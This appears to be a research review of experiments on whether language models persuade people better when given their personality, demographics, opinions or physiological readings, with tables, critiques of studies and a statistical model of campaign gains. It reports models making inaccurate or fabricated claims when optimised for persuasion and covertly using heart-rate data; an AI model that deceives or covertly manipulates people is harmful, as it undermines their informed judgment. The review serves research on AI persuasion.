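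Using a person's scores to write a message made no detectable difference to how that person rated it on any of the 17 outcomes, which included how personal, appropriate and effective the message seemed. The researchers tried four ways of producing the messages, from a simple prompt to a model trained on earlier readers' feedback, and none was consistently better than the others. They did not measure whether anyone exercised more.

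Hofer and colleagues emphasize that people who happened to receive a larger share of personality-informed messages gave better ratings overall, and suggest that the benefits could build up with exposure. That would be surprising, because the share ranged only from 40% to 57%, a difference of about four of the 26 messages that a typical participant received, all in one study. The researchers also did not assign the shares at random, since the model decided whether to send each message. Chance or some other difference between the participants seems more likely than a benefit that appears across four extra messages but not in any single one.

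*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging* (Behl and Zarbock, 2025) included the full set of comparisons that research on personality lacks. GPT-4o argued against the existing views of 271 people in Germany on topics such as nuclear power and motorway speed limits. It based some arguments on the reader's political values, some on the opposite values and some on no profile.

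Average agreement afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 3.05 with the correct profile, 2.95 with the false one and 3.22 with none. The generic messages did best, though their lead over the correctly targeted ones could be due to chance. These profiles did not include personality, but as in the library example, the correct profile looked useful compared with the false one, even though the campaign would have done at least as well without a profile.

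Generic messages are also getting better. In another experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, with 800 participants, newer models such as GPT-5 wrote phone advertisements that used general persuasion techniques and ignored personality. A person chose the best text, and an image generator supplied the pictures. Participants preferred these advertisements to human-made ones 59% of the time. Better models may improve tailored messages too, but those messages will have to beat better generic ones.

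Most participants in the personality experiments lived in Britain, the United States or China. *AI meets politics* (2026) covers 15 countries and examines AI-generated political messages targeted by personality, age or political orientation. This comparison is useful to campaigns because age and political orientation are usually much easier to find out than personality.

### Models that play the reader

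Some researchers test tailored messages on a language model that plays a person with a certain personality. This is fast and cheap, but it does not show how real people respond.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could change a simulated person's opinions, outlook or behaviour in conversation. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the person from a written profile, which included personality traits and speaking style, and also scored how persuasive the conversation had been. Giving the persuading model the same profile raised its scores by an average of 18%.

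That gain is much larger than most of those in the experiments with people, but it is about what one would expect from the set-up. One model uses the profile to play the reader, and the other uses it to predict how that reader will respond. If both models associate openness with art and adventure, an artistic message will suit the simulated reader whether or not it would suit a real person high in openness.

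Han and colleagues compared their simulated people with real ones in 50 conversations involving five participants. Scores for the real and simulated conversations correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, but DeepSeek-v3.2 scored both. The comparison did not test whether seeing a real person's profile helps a model persuade that person.

Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, used a similar method for corrections of fake news. One model rewrote the corrections for each of the Big Five traits, and another, simulating those traits, judged them. Researchers can use such judgments to check before an experiment whether a model recognises the tailoring, but not to learn whether an anxious or outgoing person would be more likely to believe the correction.

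*A Thousand Faces* (2026) gives its simulated readers personal experiences and concerns as well. The added detail may make them more convincing characters, but researchers would still have to check their reactions against those of real people. For example, a model playing an anxious reader, one high in neuroticism, might well respond to an advertisement about safety, but the anxious people in Meguellati and colleagues' experiment did not.

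### The experiments with people

The newest model in the experiments below is the July 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, and most of the positive results come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Effects marked β or d are in standard deviations. "Payment" means the amount people said they would pay or donate.

| Experiment | Model | People | Matched to | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues, 1a and 1b | None (real advertisements) | 440 and 804 | Openness | Worse-fitting advertisements | Ratings: b = −0.07 and −0.08 |
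| 2a | GPT-3 | About 800 | Openness | Worse-fitting advertisements | Ratings: b = −0.01, not significant |
| 2b | GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 800 | Openness | Worse-fitting advertisements | Ratings: b = −0.03 |
| Matz and colleagues, 1a | GPT-3 | 120 | Four traits | Opposite version | Preference: extraversion β = 0.40, openness 0.36, conscientiousness 0.29, agreeableness not significant |
| 1b | GPT-3 | 471 | Four traits | Opposite version | Preference: extraversion β = 0.29, conscientiousness 0.20, openness 0.16, agreeableness not significant |
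| 2 (sneakers) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 192 | Four traits | Opposite version | Preference: extraversion and openness β = 0.19, others not significant |
| 3a | GPT-3 | 192 | Extraversion, openness | Advertisements for other traits | Ratings: β = 0.35 and 0.24. Payment: 0.26 and 0.15 (second not significant) |
| 3b | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 196 | Political ideology | Speeches for the other side | Ratings: β = 0.18. Payment: 0.24 |
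| 3c | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 320 | Extraversion, political ideology | Opposite version | Ratings: β = 0.25 and 0.23. Payment: not significant |
| 4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 297 | Most extreme of three traits | Generic message | Rome: ratings β = 0.31, payment 0.24. Sneakers: not significant |
| Meguellati and colleagues, 1 | GPT-3.5 | 400 | Openness, neuroticism | Readers without the trait | Openness: 0.43 to 0.60 points higher out of 5. Neuroticism: not significant |
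| Xu and colleagues, 1 | GPT-4 | 189 | Openness, conscientiousness | Opposite version | One of four combinations: d = 0.64 to 0.72 |
| 2 | GPT-4 | 219 | Openness, conscientiousness | Opposite version | Nearly all tests: d = 0.32 to 0.45 |
| 3 | GPT-4 | 210 | Four traits | Opposite version | 16 of 18 tests: d = 0.27 to 0.68 |
| Hofer and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 90 | All five traits | Messages written without trait scores | No detectable difference in ratings |
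| Behl and Zarbock | GPT-4o | 271 | Political values | Generic and mismatched messages | Agreement from 1 to 9: matched 3.05, generic 3.22, mismatched 2.95 |

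## Does knowing a person's demographics and opinions make a model more persuasive?

The largest experiments on tailoring by language models mostly found that giving the model a profile of the person adds little or nothing to its persuasiveness. These experiments gave models people's age, party or stated opinions, but hardly any gave them personality scores, so the results apply only indirectly to messages tailored to personality. They are still useful because most of the experiments measured changes of opinion and compared tailored messages with generic ones that the model was also told to make persuasive.

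### Written messages

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 argue for four policy positions, using a correct profile of the reader, a false one or none. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with reading no message.

| Issue | Correct profile | False profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
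| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average the generic arguments did best, but their 1.4-point lead over the correctly targeted ones could be due to chance. On China and NATO, the correctly targeted arguments were at least a third less effective than the generic ones, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The correctly targeted arguments on NATO beat the falsely targeted ones by 4.7 points, which would have looked like a clear success for tailoring if generic arguments had not also been tested. Renewable energy was already so popular that no argument made much difference.

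Messages that drew on nine facts about the reader did no better than messages that drew on one, and no single fact was more useful than the others. People aged 46 and over responded more strongly to targeted messages than younger people did. This difference may be a fluke, because the researchers also looked for differences by sex, education, party, religion and political engagement and found none.

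Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for everybody. GPT-4 may predict a group's beliefs inaccurately. Or it may predict the average member's beliefs accurately but write for that stereotype, which puts off people who don't fit it. If the first explanation is right, a profile wouldn't help, and it would do harm only if it drew GPT-4 away from its best argument.

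Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from using a profile either. In May 2024 they asked 1,862 Americans about immigration and another 1,819 about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 then argued against each person's position. Some people read a generic message, others read one based on their characteristics and beliefs, and a third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly. The researchers expected the targeted message to beat the generic one and the conversation to beat both, but all three moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points.

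These experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more between messages. If a generic message moved opinion by 3 points and targeting added another point, the experiments could miss that gain, even though it would make the message a third more effective.

Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the main argument of every text. The targeted and generic messages were worded differently but made largely the same main arguments. GPT-4 seems to have used the information about the reader mostly to reword an argument it would have made anyway, much as it did with the personality descriptions in Xu and colleagues' smartwatch advertisements.

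Two experiments with real money gave conflicting results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Each participant saw six posts, some written for their own group, some for a very different group and some for everybody. Participants could split a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

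In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

Both experiments used the same model posts but different human writers. Those in the first had academic training in behavioural science, while those in the second were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves and competing for a prize. The donation gain is an average over human and model posts, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two. But readers in the second experiment rated the model's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), so some of the gain may come from the human writers' familiarity with their audience.

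Readers rated the model's mistargeted posts only 4.55. Since correct profiles didn't raise ratings and false ones clearly lowered them, a campaign with bad data would have done better to use none. But real mistakes should do less damage, because Caffier and colleagues' false profiles were wrong about all four characteristics at once.

### Did the models have the wrong facts?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had both worked on the personality-matched iPhone advertisements, objected to the 2024 study of GPT-4 in a letter to the journal. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer two of their points in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*.

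Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages, and Hackenburg and Margetts agree. In Hackenburg and Margetts's data, people who read a message tailored to them were only about 4 percentage points more likely than others to say it would best persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. The experiment therefore tested what GPT-4 does with a profile and a simple instruction, not the best that tailoring could achieve. Hackenburg and Margetts had already said in the original paper that later models or other methods might do better.

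Teeny and Matz say a null result was to be expected from a profile of "simple sociodemographics", unlike one based on the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research. Hackenburg and Margetts find this puzzling, because decades of research link party, race, age and sex to political attitudes and votes. They add that campaigns can actually get these facts.

A person's party surely predicts their opinion of NATO better than the personality trait of openness does. But predicting an opinion is different from knowing how to change it, and a personality trait might indicate how a person likes to be addressed. Neither side's experiments can settle this, because neither side compared the two kinds of profile on the same task. Hackenburg and Margetts have the stronger argument in practice, since a campaign can often look up age and party but usually has to infer personality.

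In a small experiment, *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini, which in some debates was given both their demographics and their Big Five scores. The most successful version of the model had a 51% chance of moving someone towards its side, compared with 32% for a written argument by a person. That version had the person's profile, but it could also reply to them and used made-up statistics. The written argument had none of these features, so the comparison doesn't show whether the profile helped.

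### Conversations

In 2025, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* seemed to show that a chatbot is much more persuasive in a debate when it has a profile of the other person. In the experiment, 900 Americans each spent ten minutes debating a topic, such as school uniforms, with either GPT-4 or another person. The researchers assigned the sides at random. Half the opponents could see the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent, compared with a human opponent who saw no profile.

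| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Person with a profile | −16% | −42% to +23% |

Only the first result is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the profile made the difference, because the interval for GPT-4 without a profile is wide and overlaps heavily with the one above it. Finding out what the profile added requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 with each other.

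The original paper reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with a profile and GPT-4 without one (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the profile raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The correction withdrew the statement that GPT-4 with a profile strongly outperforms GPT-4 without one, and it advises caution in crediting personalisation for the result.

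The corrected estimate converts to a d of about 0.22, with a range from roughly zero to 0.45, so the debates are compatible with either no benefit or a very large one. The 81% figure compares a model that has a profile of its opponent with a person who has none. Timm and colleagues mistakenly cite it as the gain from giving a model its opponent's demographics.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues give a more precise answer in a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about political issues, for nine minutes on average. They tried three ways of using personal information.

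The simplest way to personalize the model's arguments was to put information about the participant in the prompt. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words, and the model received both.

In the second method, the researchers trained models further on earlier conversations and information about the person in each one, so that a model could learn which arguments had been used with which people. This information included the person's opinion and explanation, plus nine facts such as age, sex, ideology and party.

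The third method used a separate reward model, trained on the same kind of information to predict how persuasive a reply would be to a particular person. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness.

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5-point effect of conversations without it, an increase of about a twentieth. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

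An effect this small helps to explain why other studies disagree. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 34,000 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.43-point effect. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues and by Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit, but they were far too small to detect an effect of this size reliably, so their results are consistent with this one.

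Other changes made a bigger difference:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model without personal data, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, open models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

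The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the newer one was presumably more persuasive because of how OpenAI had trained it to respond. Prompting for facts and evidence made a model more persuasive than a basic prompt that said only "Be as persuasive as you can". A prompt for moral reframing, a form of tailoring that presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic prompt.

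These experiments gave the models people's opinions on the issue under discussion, and often their reasons. Knowing how extraverted someone is would probably not do more to change their mind about a policy. Personality may matter more for products, where taste counts for more than argument, but these experiments covered only politics.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The researchers had a model with web search check more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84). When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For a chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. However, the false claims do not seem to be what persuades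 people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the gain from personalisation faded at the same rate, less than 0.2 points would be left.

Studies of charitable giving have found larger effects from "personalised" conversations, but they do not show what the personalisation contributed. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked 1,952 people to divide a dollar between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A personalised conversation increased donations to the foundation by 46.6%, and a fixed message from a model increased them by 28.7%. A third group had a control conversation, but no group had an unpersonalised conversation about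 malaria. The difference between the two increases could therefore come from the back-and-forth or from hearing more about malaria.

The researchers may have come to doubt their original interpretation. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* appears to be a later account of the same experiment. It drops "personalized" from the title and attributes the donations to compelling evidence.

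### Heart rate and pupil size

A model can also use physiological data about the person it is trying to persuade. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model was given the person's heart rate and pupil size and told to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. Participants did not learn about this until halfway through.

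Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the readings. That is nearly 10 points on a 0–100 scale, more than 20 times the gain from personalisation in the British experiments, but given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from 1 to 18 points.

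The study also doesn't show that the model could interpret the readings. The chatbot was instructed to adapt its tone only when it received them. It also asked fewer questions in those conversations. 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the readings. Asking fewer questions and making more assertions might make a chatbot more persuasive even if the readings came from someone else. The researchers could have tested this by sending the model another person's readings in some conversations.

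The advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after participants learned about the sensing. Disclosure may protect people, but it always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also explain the drop.

### Why information might matter more

The best evidence on what makes chatbots persuasive comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared how well people and models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 argued about British policies by text message. The models moved opinion by about 13 to 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite debaters.

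The researchers then tried to close the gap. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They also made some of the models write roughly as briefly and slowly as a debater.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
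| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| Models at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| Models without limits | 294 | under 1 | about 14 |

Coaching did not reliably help the debaters, but the limits on the models removed their entire advantage over the debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. People rated the restricted models much lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much they had learned from them, but ratings of feeling understood fell only about half as much.

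This is strong evidence that the amount a model writes matters. The evidence that claims are the reason is weaker, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, and longer replies contain more of everything. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. In the British experiments of 2025, each additional claim was also associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. On that estimate, personalisation had about the same effect as one and a half more claims per conversation.

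In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These are ways of adapting to the individual, yet these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A long list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

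The second possibility would make a profile largely redundant. Suppose there are ten reasons to keep the town library open in the evening, and any given resident would find three of them convincing. A notice that gives one reason at random has a 30% chance of giving a convincing one, and a good profile might raise that to 45%. A chatbot that gives five of the ten reasons, without knowing anything about the resident, has a 92% chance of including at least one convincing reason, so a profile could add at most 8 percentage points.

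If each claim makes a message slightly more persuasive to everybody, there is even less to tailor. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) conclude that their results favour theories in which people differ little in how they respond to a message, as Coppock and colleagues had found for campaign advertisements.

The third possibility is more worrying because it means people may not weigh the claims at all. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

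On this account, a profile should help most when there is little room for information. That may be one reason the debates with GPT-4 suggested a larger benefit, since the model was told to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. But the short donation posts gave mixed results, so brevity alone doesn't make tailoring work. Information isn't always the best approach either. The 2026 paper cites earlier research in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

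Most of the persuasive effect of these conversations also wore off. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Adapting without a profile

An ordinary conversation gives a chatbot much of what a profile would contain. Suppose a resident tells the library's chatbot, "I never go out after dark, so why should I pay for evening hours?" The model can reply that they cost a few pence a week, or that they are mainly for schoolchildren. It can answer the objection without data on the resident's age or neuroticism, and a profile might not have revealed the objection.

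The 0.43 points don't measure the full value of adapting to a person, because in the British experiments the models without personal information still read everything people wrote to them, over seven turns on average. Personalisation could add only what people had not already revealed. Even the opinions and reasons some models received in advance would often have come up within a message or two.

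The persuasive effect of this kind of adaptation is harder to estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, perhaps because their conversations lasted a few minutes at most. A longer conversation also delivers more information, so it could be more persuasive even if the model ignored everything the person said.

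Researchers could separate the effect of reading more claims from the effect of having one's own objections answered by showing some participants the replies a model wrote to someone else with the same initial opinion. Those participants would read as many claims, but the claims would be responses to another person's objections.

The same problem affects any study that credits personalisation for the success of a whole conversation. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, for example, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested individualised conversations with GPT-4o about transgender rights and found a significant effect. To learn how much of such an effect comes from what the model knew beforehand, researchers need a comparison conversation in which the model starts with no information about the person but can otherwise respond in the same way.

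## How many people would tailoring to inferred personality move?

Tailoring one message to the inferred personalities of a million people might win over about 100 more of them than sending everyone the same version. This estimate, calculated below, rests on rough assumptions and could be more than ten times too high or about four times too low. The best-known published estimate, from Simchon and colleagues, is far larger, at 2,490 people in every 100,000, or 24,900 in a million.

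### What the 2,490 people did

In a simulation, tailoring slightly raised people's ratings of an advertisement. Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 ratings on their five-point scale of perceived persuasiveness, first with the median mismatch between reader and advertisement and then with no mismatch. With no mismatch, 2,490 more ratings passed their cut-off of 3, the midpoint of the scale. This measure counts someone as persuaded if their rating rises from 2.97 to 3.04, but not if it rises from 3.5 to 3.9. The simulation did not include people's opinions of the cause or their votes.

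The comparison is also generous, because having no mismatch requires the advertisement's openness score to equal the reader's exactly, which would take a separate version for nearly every reader. The paper's larger figure, 11,405 people, comes from comparing the worst possible fit with the best.

Simchon and colleagues do not say which of their four experiments they simulated, but a rough calculation suggests they used the results for real advertisements, not those for advertisements rewritten by language models. If ratings follow a bell curve around the midpoint with a standard deviation of one point, and the median mismatch is about one standard deviation, the effects for real advertisements would move about 2,800 to 3,200 people in 100,000 past the cut-off. The effect would be about 1,200 people for ChatGPT's versions and about 400 for GPT-3's.

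### Do ratings predict persuasion?

Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. The figure comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis of 40 results. The correlation covers only attitudes, not intentions, and includes an upward correction for unreliable measurement.

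The bigger problem is that this correlation describes differences between people, not between messages. Smokers who are already thinking of quitting tend to find anti-smoking advertisements convincing, and they are also more likely to quit, so their ratings would predict their behaviour even if the advertisements had no effect. A campaign needs to know whether the notice that readers rate higher also changes more minds.

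In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages to test whether ratings predict which message is more effective. The higher-rated message was the more effective one in 58% of them, which was not reliably better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' order by rating and by actual effect was −0.05.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, answer this criticism by citing a longitudinal experiment in which vaping-prevention advertisements that people found more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later. They add that their own scale covers attitudes and intentions, with items such as "I would click on this link after seeing the ad".

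The second point has some support. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which covers 317 studies, found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. But liking an advertisement is a different attitude from agreeing with its cause, and clicking on it is a very different behaviour from voting.

Neither side's evidence quite applies to a matching effect. O'Keefe asked whether ratings identify the message that works better on average, while a matching effect means a message works better for some readers than for others. Ratings might be good for detecting one but not the other. Even if ratings carried over to attitudes at the full 0.41, the effects would be small. On a 0–100 opinion scale with a standard deviation of 20, one standard deviation of mismatch would reduce a real advertisement's effect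 by about 0.6 points and a ChatGPT version's by about 0.2 points.

### What an inaccurate profile costs

A simple model shows how much of the benefit survives when a campaign has to infer its readers' traits. Suppose the town library has two versions of its notice, an adventurous one (M = +1) and a familiar one (M = −1). The shift in a reader's opinion, in percentage points, is

y = a + mM + bTM

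Here a is the average effect of the two versions, and T is the reader's openness in standard deviations from the mean. The effects of the two versions differ by 2m for the average reader, and that difference changes by 2b with each standard deviation of openness, so b measures how much the fit with personality matters.

The library doesn't know T. It has an inferred score S, also in standard deviations, which correlates with T at r. If both follow bell curves, a reader with an inferred score of S has an expected openness of rS, so the expected effect of sending that reader version M is

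a + M(m + brS)

The best policy is to send the adventurous version when m + brS is positive and the familiar one when it is negative.

If neither version is better on average, m is 0. Sending everybody the same version then moves opinion by a, because the readers it suits and the readers it doesn't suit cancel out. Sending each reader the version that fits their inferred score adds br times the average distance of a score from the mean, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80:

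gain = 0.80 × b × r

With b = 2 points, the gain is 1.6 points if the trait is known perfectly and 0.48 points if it is inferred at r = 0.3, a typical accuracy for inferences from written text.

When one version is better on average, the fair comparison is with sending everybody that version, and the gain shrinks to

gain = 2br × [φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))], where k = m/(br)

Here φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at k, and Φ(k) is the share of people below k. If m = br = 0.6, then k = 1 and the gain is 1.2 × (0.242 − 0.159), or about 0.10 points.

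| Accuracy of the inferred trait (r) | Gain if neither version is better (points) | Gain if one is better by m = 0.6 (points) | Readers who should get the less popular version when m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 1.60 | 1.07 | 38% |
| 0.56 (Facebook Likes, 2015) | 0.89 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 0.44 (chatbot that covertly assesses personality) | 0.70 | 0.26 | 25% |
| 0.3 (typical for written text) | 0.48 | 0.10 | 16% |
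| 0.12 (short chat with a helpful assistant) | 0.19 | 0.001 | 0.6% |

Inference error does more damage when one version is better overall, because a weak signal about a reader rarely justifies sending the worse one. At r = 0.3 and m = 0.6, a campaign that ignored this and split its audience at the average would move opinion 0.12 points less than if it had sent everyone the better version.

The value of b is illustrative. It implies a gap of 3.2 points between matched and mismatched messages when traits come from a questionnaire, which is within the 2 to 5 points that experiments before language models made plausible. Some experiments find a larger gap than the general public would show. Carrella and colleagues, for example, recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness. They are on average 1.16 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.80 for everybody, so on this model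 the matching effect would be about 45% larger among them.

The gains from matching all five traits would total 2.4 points at r = 0.3 if a campaign could do so without weakening any of the five appeals and no version were better on average. There is little reason to expect that, because ChatGPT tended to give each trait its own sentence, and exercise messages based on all five scores did no better than messages written without the scores.

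For votes, b should be much smaller than 2. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Hewitt and colleagues had access to every test on one company's platform, so publication bias is not a problem.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation between advertisements (points) |
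|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For a presidential advertisement, a b of 2 would mean that fit with one personality trait mattered more than twice as much as the whole advertisement. If matching matters in the same proportion as it would for a policy message that moves opinion by 5 points, b would be about 0.3.

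The last column of the table gives an idea of how large m might be. Two advertisements picked at random from the 2018 elections would differ by about 1.7 points on average, which corresponds to an m of 0.8. For the presidential race, m would be about 0.2. Two versions of one text should differ less than two separate advertisements, so an m of 0.6 is rather high for political messages. But even a small m can matter. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford replotted the data of Simchon and colleagues and found that ratings varied far more between advertisements, and between readers, than they did with personality match.

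Hewitt and colleagues also found that features such as a negative tone, new facts or an appeal to anger did not consistently predict which advertisements worked. O'Keefe and Hoeken reached a similar conclusion in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), from 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story. A campaign therefore can't work out m from theory and has to test its messages.

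### Why the studies disagree

The same model explains why experiments that compare matched with mismatched messages keep finding gains that mostly disappear when researchers add a generic message. If q is how much better the generic message is than the average of the two tailored versions, then

matched − mismatched = 2 × 0.80 × b × r

matched − generic = 0.80 × b × r − q

The first line does not include the quality of the generic message. An experiment with only matched and mismatched messages will find a gain whenever b is above zero, however good or bad both versions are. That gain is twice what tailoring could achieve over an average version, because half of it comes from the harm done by the mismatched message, which a sensible campaign would not send on purpose.

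Three experiments from the previous sections included all three kinds of message. None used personality, but the logic is the same for any profile.

| Experiment | Matched minus mismatched | Matched minus generic |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts, average of four issues (points of opinion) | +1.71 | −1.37 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, NATO only | +4.66 | −2.75 |
| Behl and Zarbock (agreement, 1 to 9) | +0.10 | −0.17 |
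| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment, model's posts (ratings, 1 to 7) | +0.38 | −0.01 |

In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, half the gap between matched and mismatched messages is 0.86 points, which is the model's estimate of how much fit helped. The generic message was 2.2 points better than the average of the other two. Fit helped, but GPT-4 wrote a better argument when it didn't have to tailor it to a profile. Some of these differences could be due to chance, so the results are consistent with the model but don't prove it.

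The exceptions fit too. Matz and colleagues' tailored advertisements for Rome beat a generic one, but the generic text was weak, so q was probably low or negative. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, a profile hardly changed GPT-4's main arguments, so b and q would both be close to zero. All the messages should then do about equally well, and they did.

The large gain that Tappin and colleagues found on one issue has a similar explanation. They could target people by facts such as party affiliation, the example MIT News gives. A campaign can often look up someone's party, so r is close to 1, and on some issues Democrats and Republicans respond to different arguments, so b is large. When personality is inferred, r is usually not close to 1, and b may not be large either.

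### One campaign, a million people

All these gains apply to people who have just read a message because a researcher asked them to. To estimate what a real campaign would achieve, suppose it has a list of a million people and one policy message in two versions. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- **Conversion.** An average shift of 1 point means that 1 person in 100 changes sides. If opinions followed a bell curve around the middle of the scale with a standard deviation of 20, it would be nearly 2 in 100. If most people held firm views, it would be fewer.
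- **Reach.** The message gets to half the people on the list. This is a guess, and the results rise or fall in proportion to it.
- **Attention.** A message has 14% of the effect it has in a survey. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how the effect of a video in their survey would carry over to YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.
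- **Decay.** After a month, 38% of the effect is left. In the same study, a video and a chatbot each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points at first and by about 5 points a month later.
- **Counter-messages.** Opponents and sceptical news reports remove a quarter of what remains. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warnings reduced the effect of a conversation with a chatbot by about 2 points, when people without a warning moved by 8.4. A rival campaign could do more than a warning, or nothing at all.

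The table shows how many more people the campaign would persuade by tailoring its messages than by sending everyone the better version, or either version if they are equally good.

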